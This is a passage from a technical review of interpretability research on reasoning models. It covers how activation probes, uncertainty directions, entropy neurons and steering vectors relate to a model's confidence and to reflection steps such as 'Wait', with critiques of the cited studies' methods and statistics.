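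| Estimator | Information it uses | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model's own rating | 0.603 | 0.279 |
| Zhang and colleagues' probe | Activation at the end of one chunk | 0.598 | 0.197 |
| Token statistics | Next-token probabilities, summarised by chunk | 0.639 | 0.178 |
| Convolutional network | Activations at the ends of all chunks | 0.653 | 0.165 |
| Text encoder | The words of the trace | 0.672 | 0.160 |

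The probe ranked answers no better than the model's own rating did, though it was better calibrated. The drop from the original results is probably due in part to the unfamiliar datasets. The scoring rule may also contribute, because it gives each trace the confidence of the first chunk whose confidence exceeds a threshold, or of the last chunk if none does. If the probe gives 0.9 to the answer "8 trees" and the model later changes its answer to 9, the trace still gets the 0.9 assigned to the abandoned answer.

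The text encoder is a separate language model that sees only the words of the trace. Its lead over the best activation-based method, which had an AUROC of 0.659, is small compared with the variation between reasoning models. Still, the activations gave no clear advantage over the text. A probe that predicts correctness may rely on cues that also appear in the trace, such as hedging or repeated attempts, so showing that it detects hidden confidence requires comparing it with a text-only classifier.

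Braun and colleagues also found that correctness probes transfer poorly. They trained several kinds on 256 labelled responses from one benchmark, using the activation at the marker that ends the reasoning trace, and tested them on three other benchmarks. For Gemma 4, a linear probe's average AUROC was 0.81 on the benchmark it was trained on and 0.65 on the others. Qwen3.5 and Mistral's reasoning model Magistral showed similar drops. But a probe that used the difference between the mean activations of wrong and right responses lost at most 0.041 AUROC. Fitted probes may therefore rely partly on dataset-specific features, which a difference in means is less able to exploit.

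### Easy questions and right answers

A probe can have a high AUROC just by separating easy questions from hard ones. Suppose a model answers 90% of easy questions correctly and 10% of hard ones, and there are equally many of each. A probe that gives every answer to an easy question the same high score, and every answer to a hard question the same low score, has an AUROC of 0.90. But these scores can't be used to pick the right answer when the model gives several different answers to the same question.

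In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a model's stated confidence with confidence read from its activations by a linear probe. They trained the probe on answers to 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, using the activation at the last token before the final answer. For Qwen3-14B, the probe's expected calibration error (ECE) on new TriviaQA questions was 0.015, compared with 0.178 for stated confidence. On three other sets of factual questions, ECE ranged from 0.014 to 0.078 for the probe and from 0.436 to 0.661 for stated confidence.

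However, the probe's AUROC among different answers to the same question was only 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral-3-8B. When Xi and colleagues sampled several answers, keeping the one with the highest probe score worked about as well as a simple majority vote. The probe also missed errors that the model made consistently. Its average score was still 0.67 on multiple-choice questions where Qwen3-14B chose the same wrong answer whatever the order of the options.

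This makes Zhang and colleagues' results harder to interpret, because their AUROCs pool answers to different questions. Even the advantage of stopping at a confident answer could come partly from detecting difficulty, since a probe that detected only difficulty would stop the model early on easy problems and let it continue on hard ones. A pooled AUROC also doesn't show whether the reading for "8 trees" is lower than the reading for "9 trees" in the same trace, which is what matters for backtracking.

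### When a model computes its stated confidence

Correctness probes don't show what a model relies on when it rates its own answer. Kumaran and colleagues examined this with Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, on TriviaQA. They gave the model a question and its earlier answer, then asked it to choose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without any reasoning. The model might compute its confidence only when asked, or it might compute it while reading the answer and store the result in its activations.

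The team focused on the newline right after the answer. Activations there depend only on the text so far, so they can't be affected by a later request for confidence. If they contain a confidence signal, the model must have computed it without being asked.

To test this, they replaced the input representations of the answer tokens with averages from other questions, and the model's confidence rating fell to the lowest level. They then restored the original activation at one position in one layer and left the rest corrupted, a procedure called activation patching. Restoring the newline at layer 25 of 62 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none. Restoring the final colon before the rating recovered nearly all of it, but only after layer 30, which is consistent with a signal that travels from the newline to the colon.

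Three other experiments support this account.

- Replacing the newline's activation with an average over high- and low-confidence cases partly disrupted the ratings.
- Inserting the newline activation from a high-confidence case into a low-confidence one raised the rating, and the reverse lowered it. Swaps between cases with similar confidence had much less effect.
- With a short prompt, preventing the final colon from attending to the newline changed about 21% of the ratings. Preventing it from attending to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control.

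With the longer prompt, blocking the colon from attending directly to the newline had no effect, probably because the signal can reach the colon through the more than one hundred tokens in between. Blocking every later token from attending to the last token of the answer changed half of the ratings. Blocking every later token except the newline changed only a fifth, so the newline can relay much of the information.

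### What stated confidence is based on

Kumaran and colleagues then tested whether the stored signal is just a summary of the answer's token probabilities. Six statistics of these probabilities, including their average and minimum, together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence. The newline activations explained a further 38%. Interventions at the last token before the answer, where the model chooses the answer's first word, had no effect on stated confidence. These results are good evidence against the simplest first-order account, in which stated confidence only reflects token probabilities.

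Average token probability predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75 versus 0.71, so the additional information may not make the model better at judging its answers. Some of the extra variation could come from irrelevant features of the answer, such as how familiar its wording is.

The team repeated some of the tests with Magistral, which wrote up to 1,024 tokens before its final answer. Restoring the activation at the newline after the answer again recovered much of the rating, but replacing it with an average had no more effect than the control. Probes predicted stated confidence better as the trace went on, and at its last token they did about as well as at the newline. The model probably stores the signal in several places, so removing one copy makes no difference.

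These results make it plausible that a reasoning model also has a confidence signal after each answer it proposes, before it writes "Wait" or stops. But the tests covered only ratings of final answers to factual questions, and about 92% of Magistral's ratings were "Almost certain". They don't show whether the signal exists at an intermediate answer in a long mathematical trace.

### Separate directions for correctness and stated confidence

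Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, propose that a model's stated confidence can be poorly calibrated even when its activations contain information about correctness, because the two signals lie along different directions in the activations. They used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that weren't trained to write long reasoning traces. One prompt asked only for an answer, another only for the model's confidence that it could answer correctly, and a joint prompt asked for both.

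The base version of Qwen2.5-7B attempted each question 50 times, and its accuracy on a question was the share of attempts that were right. A linear probe on activations from the answer-only prompt explained 55% of the variation in accuracy between held-out questions. A probe on activations from the confidence-only prompt explained 85% of the variation in stated confidence. The two probes' directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer.

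A low cosine between two probes isn't strong evidence that the signals they read are unrelated. In a space with Qwen2.5-7B's 3,584 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, positive or negative. Probes at right angles can also give similar readings. For example, if two numbers in the activations almost always rise and fall together and each probe reads one of them, the probes have a cosine of zero but their outputs nearly always agree.

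Miao and Ungar got a different result when they compared difference-in-means directions. Under the confidence-only prompt, the direction from low to high confidence had a cosine of up to +0.26 with the direction from low to high accuracy, far more than expected by chance. Under the joint prompt, the cosine was as low as −0.63. They call this reversal the "reasoning contamination effect" and attribute it to the model reasoning while it rates its confidence. But they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so the reversal may come from the instruction to do both tasks, or from differences between the questions in each group, rather than from the reasoning.

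Comparing the signals' calibration, as Xi and colleagues did, gives better evidence of a gap between them. Miao and Ungar also report that calibration improved four- to sevenfold when they estimated accuracy with a probe and steered the model's stated confidence to match that estimate.

### Training a model to state what a probe reads

Users who see only a model's text can't probe its activations, so Xi and colleagues used the probe to create training data. They sampled 20 traces for each TriviaQA question and replaced the confidence stated in each trace with the probe's score, leaving the reasoning and answer unchanged. In one example, Qwen3-14B named York as the first UK city to be a European City of Culture and gave its confidence as 85%. The correct answer is Glasgow. The probe's score was 0.665, so they changed the stated confidence to 66% and kept York as the answer.

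A second model rejected traces in which the wording no longer matched the number, such as "definitely true" next to 35%. The team then trained the base version of the model on 10,000 of the remaining traces. The table shows results on the three sets of factual questions that weren't used in training.

| Qwen3-14B | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original stated confidence | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Trained on traces with unchanged ratings | 0.522 | 0.723 |
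| Trained on the share of samples that were right | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Trained on the probe score for each trace | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Trained on the average probe score for each question | 0.099 | 0.785 |

Training on unchanged ratings made little difference, so nearly all the gain came from the new ratings. Averaging the probe score over a question's samples worked slightly better than using a separate score for each trace. This fits the earlier finding that the probe mainly provides information about the question.

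The share of sampled answers that were right estimates the model's accuracy on the training questions better than the probe score does, but surprisingly, it was a worse training target. Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's scores are easier to learn because they depend only on information in the model's activations. Differences in accuracy that the activations don't reflect can only be memorised question by question.

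*ConfTuner*, which trains only the final rating, ranked answers better than probe-based training, with an AUROC of 0.815, and had a similar ECE of 0.125. Among responses that also stated a confidence during the reasoning, *ConfTuner*'s final rating differed from it by more than 20 points in 28% of cases, compared with 0.1% after training on the probe's scores. A well-calibrated final rating may therefore not match the confidence the model expresses in its trace, which matters for studies of reflection.

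### U-Space: from words to directions

Braun and colleagues' method, U-Space, starts from 61 English words for uncertainty, such as "unclear" and "dubious", and 348 that suggest certainty, such as "doubtless". A language model sorts both lists by similarity of meaning into four categories: ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. The method doesn't need ratings or answers labelled right or wrong.

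The next step is to find out what each word corresponds to in the middle of the network. For this, the method uses an average Jacobian, a table that records how a small change in the residual stream at one layer typically affects the final layer at the same position and later ones. The researchers estimate it from ordinary text. The direction for a word a is then

gₐ = (W J̄)ᵀ eₐ

J̄ is the average Jacobian, W converts the final residual stream into logits, and eₐ selects the word a. The result is the direction in which a small change to the activation raises the word's logit the most, on average. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the logit of "unclear" rises by 3 for each unit added to the first and by 4 for each unit added to the second. The direction for "unclear" is then (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length one.

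For each category, the method averages the directions for the uncertainty words and subtracts the average for the certainty words. If the certainty average in the toy example is (0.8, 0.6), the difference is (−0.2, 0.2). Most of the original direction cancels because the two kinds of word share it. The method then adjusts the four category directions so that they are at right angles to each other and each has length one.

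The categories come from word lists, so the researchers checked whether the model makes similar distinctions. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a problem was present, without using any words for doubt. In one pair, a kitten's tag gave its weight as either 9 or 4 kilograms. They averaged the differences in Qwen3.5's activations over twelve pairs and converted the resulting direction into words. The top two words were "dubious" and "suspicious". For ambiguous problems, "ambiguous" ranked second among 248,320 tokens. The directions for ambiguity, incompleteness and conflicting evidence overlapped considerably, with cosine similarities of 0.51 to 0.65.

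### From directions to a score

To score a token, the method measures how far its activation points along each of the four directions. It rescales these four values to a combined length of one, giving α₁ to α₄, and computes

A = √(Σ sᵢ²), where sᵢ = ln(1 + exp(2αᵢ))

The function inside the sum is always positive, so leaning away from one kind of doubt can't cancel out leaning towards another. A is about 2.63 if the activation leans equally towards all four categories, 2.44 if it leans towards only one, and 0.63 if it leans equally away from all four.

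The rescaling removes the size of the original values, so the score depends on the balance between doubt and certainty, not on how strongly the activation points towards either. If the other three values are zero, an activation that barely points towards "ambiguity" gets the same score as one that points strongly towards it.

For the whole trace, the method reads A once, at the marker that ends the reasoning, and multiplies it by the average token entropy H̄:

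S = A × H̄

Braun and colleagues include entropy because A covers only uncertainty that the model could put into words, while entropy reflects its output probabilities. They cite evidence that stated confidence predicts whether a model declines to answer even after accounting for those probabilities, so stated confidence and entropy should carry different information. They average the entropy because a sum would grow with the length of the trace.

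S is A multiplied by average entropy, which avoids having to choose weights for the two parts. A trace with an A of 2.4 and an average entropy of 0.20 nats has an S of 0.48, and a trace with 1.5 and 0.30 nats has an S of 0.45. Measuring entropy in bits would make both scores 1.44 times as large and leave their order unchanged. If the method added the two parts instead, changing the unit could change which trace ranked higher.

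### Controlling for length

Wrong answers tend to follow longer traces. Braun and colleagues found that the median wrong response was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark. A measure can therefore seem to detect doubt when it mainly tracks length. To control for length, they sorted the responses from each model on each benchmark into ten groups by length, computed AUROC within each group and averaged the results.

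The table gives averages over Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral on four benchmarks. For AUROC, wrong responses are the positive cases.

| Measure | AUROC, all lengths together | AUROC, similar lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| Semantic entropy, from ten samples | 0.678 | 0.660 |
| Average token entropy | 0.673 | 0.659 |
| Activation score A alone | 0.710 | 0.669 |
| Full U-Space score | 0.711 | 0.692 |

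Without controlling for length, counting tokens did better than average entropy, but among responses of similar length it was barely better than chance. The activation score's AUROC also fell by about 0.04 with the control, so part of its apparent success came from length. The drop was largest for Gemma 4, from 0.731 to 0.663.

Controlling for length also makes the benefit of multiplying by entropy clearer. Across all lengths, the full score was hardly better than A alone, and for Magistral it was worse. Among responses of similar length, it was better than either of its parts for all three models. The improvement over average entropy was only about 0.03, but the method doesn't require labelled answers or repeated sampling.

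A model that is unsure often reasons for longer, so length may be a legitimate sign of doubt, and it makes sense to use it when predicting errors. Comparing traces of similar length tests a narrower question, which is whether the activations contain a signal separate from length.

About 77% of Gemma 4's traces contained none of the uncertainty words, and the full score worked as well on these as on the others, so it doesn't simply count such words. These traces could still express doubt in other ways, though. Converting the activation at the end marker directly into words didn't help, because uncertainty words almost never appeared among the 15 most likely. The signal is apparently present but weak compared with everything else in the activation.

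U-Space also gives a reading at every token, so it could be useful for studying reflection. Steering along its directions can make a model hesitate. But Braun and colleagues validated the score only at the end of the trace and illustrated the token-level readings with single examples. They did not test whether the readings rise before "Wait" or fall after a check that confirms an answer.

### Entropy neurons

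Some neurons affect how certain a model appears without favouring any particular word. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues described these "entropy neurons" in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), according to a summary by Kumaran and colleagues. They are in the last feed-forward network, just before the model converts the residual stream into logits.

Before the model computes its logits, a normalisation step divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. An entropy neuron makes the residual stream larger by adding a component in a direction that has almost no effect on the logits, so the division shrinks everything else in it. Suppose the rest of the residual stream has a length of 1 and the neuron adds 1.73 at right angles to it. The total length becomes √(1² + 1.73²) ≈ 2, so after the division the rest is half as large as it would be without the neuron.

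Halving the logits has the same effect as doubling the temperature. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, entropy rises from 0.83 to 1.02 nats, while the order of the tokens stays the same. If the neuron becomes less active, the distribution sharpens again. Flattening the distribution is a form of hedging, because it limits the penalty in training when the most likely token is wrong.

The same study described token-frequency neurons, which shift the distribution towards or away from each token's overall frequency. Both kinds of neuron adjust the output at the last step and don't explain how the model assesses an answer earlier in the network. U-Space reads activations about two-thirds of the way through the layers, so A can't reflect what entropy neurons do later at the same token, but average token entropy can.

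Entropy neurons could in principle raise token entropy around a "Wait" without changing the model's confidence in its answer. The 2024 study predates DeepSeek-R1, and the later studies of latent confidence described here did not test these neurons in reasoning models. A direct test would hold their activity at its average value throughout a trace and measure how much of the rise in entropy near reflections remained.

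## What in the activations drives reflection, and can it be turned up or down?

Activations just before a reflection differ from those at other points in a trace. Shifting them along a direction fitted to reflective text makes a model reflect more or less. It is less clear what such a direction represents. It may track doubt about the answer, a habit of checking once an answer has appeared, or just the word "Wait".

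### Predicting a backtrack

*Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features*, a 2026 workshop paper, compares surface features of the text with linear probes on the activations as predictors of backtracking, which it defines as revising an intermediate reasoning step. Backtracking occurred in only 3% to 10% of text chunks. The judge in Yan and colleagues' audit marked 17% of steps as the start of a reflection, but a reflection that confirms earlier work doesn't count as backtracking.

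The surface features reached an AUROC of up to 0.80. The probes did better, finding up to 47% of the backtracks when the threshold was set to give false alarms on 5% of the other chunks. If the scores are bell-shaped and equally spread in both groups, an AUROC of 0.80 corresponds to finding about 32% of backtracks at that false-alarm rate, and finding 47% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.87.

Most of the probe's alarms would still be false, because backtracks are rare. In 1,000 chunks with 50 backtracks, it would find about 24 of the backtracks and raise about 48 false alarms.

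Backtracks also came in clusters, and the paper concludes that backtracking reflects a distinct internal state. But clusters would also form if a few hard questions caused most of the backtracking. In 6,000 traces by Qwen3-8B on AIME problems, *The Shape of Overthinking* found that backtracks in incorrect traces persisted and clustered late more often than those in correct traces. A probe that detected when a trace was going badly could therefore predict backtracking fairly well without detecting what triggers any particular backtrack.

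### What the activations contain before a doubt

"Wait" usually follows the end of a sentence, so a probe could appear to predict reflection just by detecting full stops. *From Emergence to Control* avoids this problem by comparing activations just before "wait" with activations at identical tokens that had no reflection in the next 100 tokens. The two groups still separated in a two-dimensional map of activations from the middle of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

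Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, turned activations into text to see what they contain at such points. The method uses a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one describes an activation in words and the other rebuilds the activation from the description. Vitenko trained the pair on Qwen3-1.7B and applied it at three paragraph breaks in each of 289 correct traces. The table shows how many descriptions contained a given word.

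| Word in the description | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before another doubt word | Before "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | 1.7% | 12.1% | 43.6% |
| "answer" | 22.5% | 58.1% | 61.6% |
| "check" | 20.8% | 53.3% | 46.7% |
| "next" | 41.5% | 20.1% | 18.7% |

The first row suggests that the activation at the paragraph break often already contains the coming "Wait". The second suggests that doubts tend to come once the model has an answer, whether or not the answer is wrong. In 1,000 other traces, Vitenko made the model answer before each paragraph of doubt. The answer was already right in 42.6% of cases, and the check left it unchanged in 97% of those. Reaching an answer may therefore be enough to trigger a check.

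The descriptions are not fully reliable. The rebuilt activations captured 63% of the variation on web and chat text but only 30% on reasoning traces. One description included a quotation that was not in the trace, though its meaning was close. Such errors probably affect all three columns, so they are unlikely to explain the large differences in the table.

### Features that promote or suppress "wait"

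A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a few directions from a long list, called features. If feature 17 has strength 2, feature 904 has strength 0.5 and the rest are zero, the activation is approximately 2v₁₇ + 0.5v₉₀₄, where v₁₇ and v₉₀₄ are the two features' directions. A crosscoder does this for two models at once. Each feature has a single strength but a separate direction in each model, so researchers can see whether both models use it.

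Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, trained crosscoders on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model, with 32,768 features. They cut 620 traces just before the first "wait" and estimated how much each feature contributed to the probability of that word:

contribution of feature j ≈ fⱼ × (vⱼ · ∇M)

Here fⱼ is the feature's strength, vⱼ is its direction in the reasoning model, and M is the total probability of "wait" across its various spellings. The gradient ∇M measures how M responds to small changes in the activation. If adding one unit of vⱼ to the activation raises M by 0.02 and the feature has a strength of 3, its contribution is 0.06. The team kept the 50 features that most promoted "wait" and the 50 that most suppressed it.

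The promoting features were most active at words such as "wait" and "But". The suppressing features were more varied. One was most active at full stops that ended the reasoning, and another at final answers to mathematics problems. More of the suppressing features than the promoting ones seemed to exist only in the reasoning model, although the team warns that this classification is imperfect. Training on long traces may therefore have given the model ways to suppress "wait" as well as produce it.

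To see what each feature does, Troitskii and colleagues steered the model along it on a single problem, finding three primes that add up to 100. Pushing up many of the promoting features quickly produced "wait wait wait", and pushing them down removed the word. These features may do little more than write "wait". The paper illustrates four features with clearer effects, three of them from the suppressing group:

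- One sent the model back to its initial approach.
- One made it recall unrelated facts.
- One made it repeat that it didn't know.
- One made it conclude, or try again when the push was reversed.

The team also steered along these four features for the first 100 tokens on 100 problems from MATH-500, where the model got 81% right without steering. Accuracy was between 79% and 84% with the suppressing features and 61% with the promoting one. The median response became 21% to 45% longer in every case, so a feature that suppresses "wait" does not necessarily shorten the reasoning. The steering was very strong, at 1.5 times the magnitude of the activation, so the drop to 61% may partly reflect general damage to the model.

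These features show what raises or lowers the probability of "wait" at places where the model went on to write it. Finding out why the model reflects rather than continues would also require examining places where it didn't write "wait".

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) tracked features in 146 episodes in which Llama-3.3-70B drifted off topic and then corrected itself. Features related to mistakes and apologies stayed low during the off-topic text, began to rise shortly before a phrase such as "Wait, that's not right", and peaked just after it began. Other features associated with self-correction were active throughout the off-topic text and declined as the correction approached. The second group may detect that something is wrong before the first group helps to produce the correction, but the timing alone doesn't show that one causes the other.

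### Separate vectors for backtracking and uncertainty

If doubt drives backtracking, the activation directions for the two should overlap. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) computed a direction for each of several behaviours in three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models. They used GPT-4o to label passages in the models' responses to 500 tasks, from logic puzzles to creative problems. A passage counted as backtracking if the model abandoned one approach for another, and as uncertainty estimation if it stated confidence or doubt. To get each behaviour's direction, they averaged the activations over its labelled passages, including the token just before each one, and subtracted the average over the whole dataset.

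On 50 new tasks, adding the vector for a behaviour made that behaviour more common, and subtracting it made it less common. The team measured how much of the text showed each behaviour but did not measure whether the answers were still right.

The backtracking and uncertainty vectors had a moderate positive cosine similarity, higher than that of most other pairs. Venhoff and colleagues attribute this overlap to models often expressing uncertainty before they change their approach, but conclude from the steering results that the two behaviours have different mechanisms.

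Two vectors can overlap because they share one component. For example, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) have a cosine of 0.5 because both end in 1. In these models, the shared component could be doubt or a conversational style. GPT-4o labelled "Hmm, let's see" as uncertainty and a sentence that began "Wait, perhaps" as backtracking, and both differ in style from the formulas and factual statements that make up much of the average.

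A better test would add the uncertainty vector and count backtracks, then add the backtracking vector and count expressions of uncertainty. Even this would measure only the doubt the model expresses, which may differ from its latent confidence.

### Steering at the start of each step

Yan and colleagues computed their reflection direction from GSM8K traces. For each attention and feed-forward block, they averaged the block's output at the first token of reflective steps and subtracted the average at the first token of other steps. If a reflective step starts with "Wait", the output at that token already depends on the word, so the direction may partly represent the word itself rather than a decision to reflect.

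At the start of each step, they added λ times the direction in all but the first six and last six layers. A negative λ suppresses reflection. The table shows results for λ = −0.96, the strongest suppression in their main experiments. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points.

| Model | Tokens, GSM8K | Accuracy, GSM8K | Tokens, MATH-500 | Accuracy, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −48.5% | −1.75 | −31.6% | −3.84 |
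| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | −43.2% | −0.08 | −32.2% | −2.22 |
| QwQ-32B | −32.4% | −0.14 | −20.9% | −0.34 |

The headline 43.2% reduction in tokens comes from the 14B model on GSM8K, where it lost almost no accuracy. On the harder MATH-500, the same model lost more than two points. Outside mathematics, the Llama model lost 6.4 points on professional accounting and 7.7 on high-school computer science, while the two larger models changed by less than a point on these subjects and on formal logic. On the programming problems in HumanEval, all three models used 20% to 24% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy.

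Yan and colleagues conclude that reflection is more redundant in stronger models. Within one family on GSM8K, the loss shrank from 1.57 points at 1.5B parameters to 0.89 at 7B and 0.08 at 14B. But the 14B model gets 95% of GSM8K right, so it has less need to check its work there. The loss on MATH-500 suggests that redundancy depends on how hard the problem is for the model as well as on the model's size.

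The intervention also reduced the text in steps without reflection keywords, which accounted for nearly half of the tokens saved in the 7B model. These steps totaled 997 tokens per trace before the intervention and 660 after, while steps with the keywords went from 492 to 120. Some of the text removed from the steps without keywords was probably reflection that the keywords missed, and some may have been calculations that a reflection would have led to.

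To see where accuracy suffered, the team sorted the MATH-500 questions by how often the Llama model normally answered them correctly.

| Normal accuracy on the question | Questions | Accuracy without steering | Accuracy with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 399 | 98.0% | 94.8% |
| 50% to 80% | 41 | 60.0% | 53.2% |
| Below 50% | 60 | 12.5% | 12.3% |

About four-fifths of the lost correct answers came from easy questions, where checks may catch occasional slips. But if the same ten samples were used both to sort the questions and to measure normal accuracy, some of this pattern is due to chance. Questions the model got right by luck would land in the easy group, and its accuracy on them would fall on any second attempt, exaggerating the loss on easy questions. The reverse would happen in the hard group, hiding part of the loss there.

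### Does the reflection direction encode uncertainty?

Yan and colleagues argue that the model's internal uncertainty triggers reflection and that their reflection direction encodes this uncertainty. Their main evidence is a classifier that predicts whether the final answer is right. Its inputs are how far the activation points along the reflection direction in each block, measured at the marker that ends the reasoning trace. They compared it with a classifier that uses the whole last-layer activation of the final token.

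| Model | AUROC, reflection direction | AUROC, last layer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.772 | 0.736 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.564 | 0.555 |

For QwQ-32B, neither classifier did much better than chance. The model gets 96.5% of GSM8K right, so one pass through the 1,319 test questions gives about 46 wrong answers. With so few wrong answers, the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04, so even 0.564 is not clearly above 0.5.

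The paper also reports F1, which combines precision and recall. The reflection classifier scored 0.948 for the Llama model and 0.976 for the 14B model. A rule that labeled every answer correct would have scored 0.948 and 0.975.

The gap of 0.134 in AUROC for the 14B model is more impressive, but the comparison gives the reflection direction two advantages. It draws on many layers instead of one, and it uses far fewer numbers, which reduces overfitting when there are few wrong answers to learn from. A classifier that used random directions in the same blocks would show how much of the gap comes from the reflection direction.

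Even a good prediction of correctness would not show that uncertainty triggers reflection. Hard questions lead to both more reflection and more errors, so any measure of reflection will tend to predict errors. The reading also comes at the end of the trace, after the model has finished reflecting. The entropy comparison from the same paper uses an earlier point, but it has a similar problem with question difficulty.

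In QwQ-32B, the direction barely predicted correctness, yet steering along it shortened GSM8K traces by a third. A direction can thus control reflection while carrying little information about whether the answer is right. Uncertainty may still play a role, since a model can be unsure of answers that turn out to be right, and QwQ-32B made too few errors for a sensitive test of whether the direction predicts correctness.

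*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that a probe could separate correct traces from wrong ones even though the model's stated confidence was nearly the same for both (4.87 and 4.55 out of 5). But choosing the trace with the lowest predicted risk of error worked no better than choosing at random. The paper concludes that the error signal is diagnostic and not causal. Its main test of causality was to insert activations from correct traces, which reduced a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy to zero at one intervention strength. Because the intervention disrupted the model so badly, the test provides little evidence about what the signal normally does.

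Changing activations along directions fitted to confidence also changes how often models backtrack, which is more direct evidence of a link between the two. Stephen Cheng and colleagues found this effect, and Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found it in Qwen3-8B in *The Value Axis*.

### Turning reflection up

In all three of Yan and colleagues' models, adding the reflection direction changed trace length by a larger factor than subtracting it did. The Llama model's GSM8K traces became 2.2 times as long with λ = +0.48 and about a third shorter with λ = −0.48. The extra text made little difference to accuracy, which changed by between −0.31 and +0.92 points across the three models and two mathematics datasets.

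*From Emergence to Control* reports larger gains for a small model. Its method strengthens or weakens whatever component of the activation h already lies along the reflection vector v:

h′ = h + αv(h · v)

With a positive α, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 84.1% to 87.4%, while its responses doubled in length from 4,755 to 9,458 tokens. Appending "wait" when the model was about to finish raised accuracy to 85.5%, with responses of 10,122 tokens. A positive α raised the 7B model's accuracy by only 0.8 points and made its responses 2.5 times as long. A negative α shortened the 7B model's responses by 32% and lowered its accuracy by 1.5 points.

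In *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models*, Chang, Lee and Wu (2025) reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that suppressing reflection is considerably easier than inducing it. They gave Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma3-4B mathematics problems with flawed solutions already written, each followed by a single word or symbol.

| What followed the flawed solution | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy, Gemma3-4B |
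|---|---|---|
| "Wait", "Alternatively" or "Check" | 39.7% | 58.6% |
| A neutral symbol | 29.5% | 33.5% |
| "Answer", "Result" or "Output" | 5.1% | 14.7% |

The team computed steering vectors as the differences between the average activations at these words, then added them at a single layer and only at the appended word. Steering towards reflection raised accuracy, but less than an explicit cue such as "Wait" did. Steering away from reflection had a larger effect.

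Chang and colleagues measured accuracy, not how much the models reflected. Raising accuracy requires the model to find and correct the error, while lowering it only requires repeating the flawed result. The asymmetry they found could therefore appear even if reflection were equally easy to start and stop. Yan and colleagues' results fit this reading, since their steering easily produced more text but few additional correct answers. The models also differ, since Chang and colleagues used small ones that had not been trained on long traces and that were looking for errors in someone else's reasoning.

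The vectors captured more than the three original cue words. A search of the vocabulary for words with similar activations found "Oops", which gave Gemma3-4B an accuracy of 70.3%, compared with 58.7% for "Wait".

### Separating reflection from other reasoning

Reflective steps differ from other steps in purpose, content, length and position, so subtracting the average activations of one group from those of the other may produce a direction that also carries useful reasoning. *Reflection Steering* (Hu, Wen et al., 2026) tried to remove the useful reasoning from this direction. It estimated a reflection direction in each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B by contrasting prompts that encouraged reflection with prompts that told the model to commit without revisiting its work. It then reduced noise with principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions in which the activations vary most.

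Next, they removed the reflection direction's component along the average of all the activations, which they treated as a stand-in for general reasoning. For example, if the reflection direction is (3, 1) and the average points along (0, 1), this leaves (3, 0), or (1, 0) when scaled to length one.

During generation, the method weakens the activation's component along the cleaned direction d:

h′ = h − (1 − α)d(d · h)

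With d = (1, 0) and α = 0.7, the activation (2, 3) becomes (1.4, 3), and (0.2, 3) becomes (0.14, 3). Subtracting a fixed 1 along d would turn the second into (−0.8, 3), even though it had hardly any reflection component to remove. The team applied the method only in the 14 layers where it reliably reduced signs of reflection in tests.

On 350 MATH-500 problems that Hu and colleagues had not used to build the direction, their method cut tokens by 23.4% and raised accuracy by 0.1 points. ReflCtrl saved 14.3% and lost 0.9 points on the same problems. On GPQA-Diamond, their method saved 21.0% and ReflCtrl saved 17.7%, and both lost 1.5 points. However, Hu and colleagues ran ReflCtrl only at λ = −0.48, half the strength at which it saved the most tokens. Their own method saved only 7% to 10% on Qwen3-8B.

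They then fixed the procedure before testing it on 500 new mathematics problems. Token use fell by 21.0% and accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. They had set one point beforehand as the largest acceptable loss in accuracy, and the data could not rule out a larger one.

The main evidence that the method separates reflection from reasoning comes from running it without the step that removes the average. On GPQA-Diamond, this increased the token saving from 20.9% to 43.4% but lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 67.2%. Hu and colleagues conclude that the step protects useful reasoning.

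But leaving out the cleaning step can also make the intervention stronger. Suppose an activation is (1, 10), with most of its length along the average direction (0, 1). Its component along the cleaned direction (1, 0) is 1. Along an uncleaned direction that overlaps slightly with the average, such as (0.98, 0.18), its component is 0.98 + 1.8 = 2.78, so the method subtracts nearly three times as much. The loss of accuracy may therefore come from stronger steering rather than from removing reasoning in particular. The average activation is also a crude proxy for general reasoning, as the team acknowledges, because it includes anything the activations have in common.

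### Useful and needless checks

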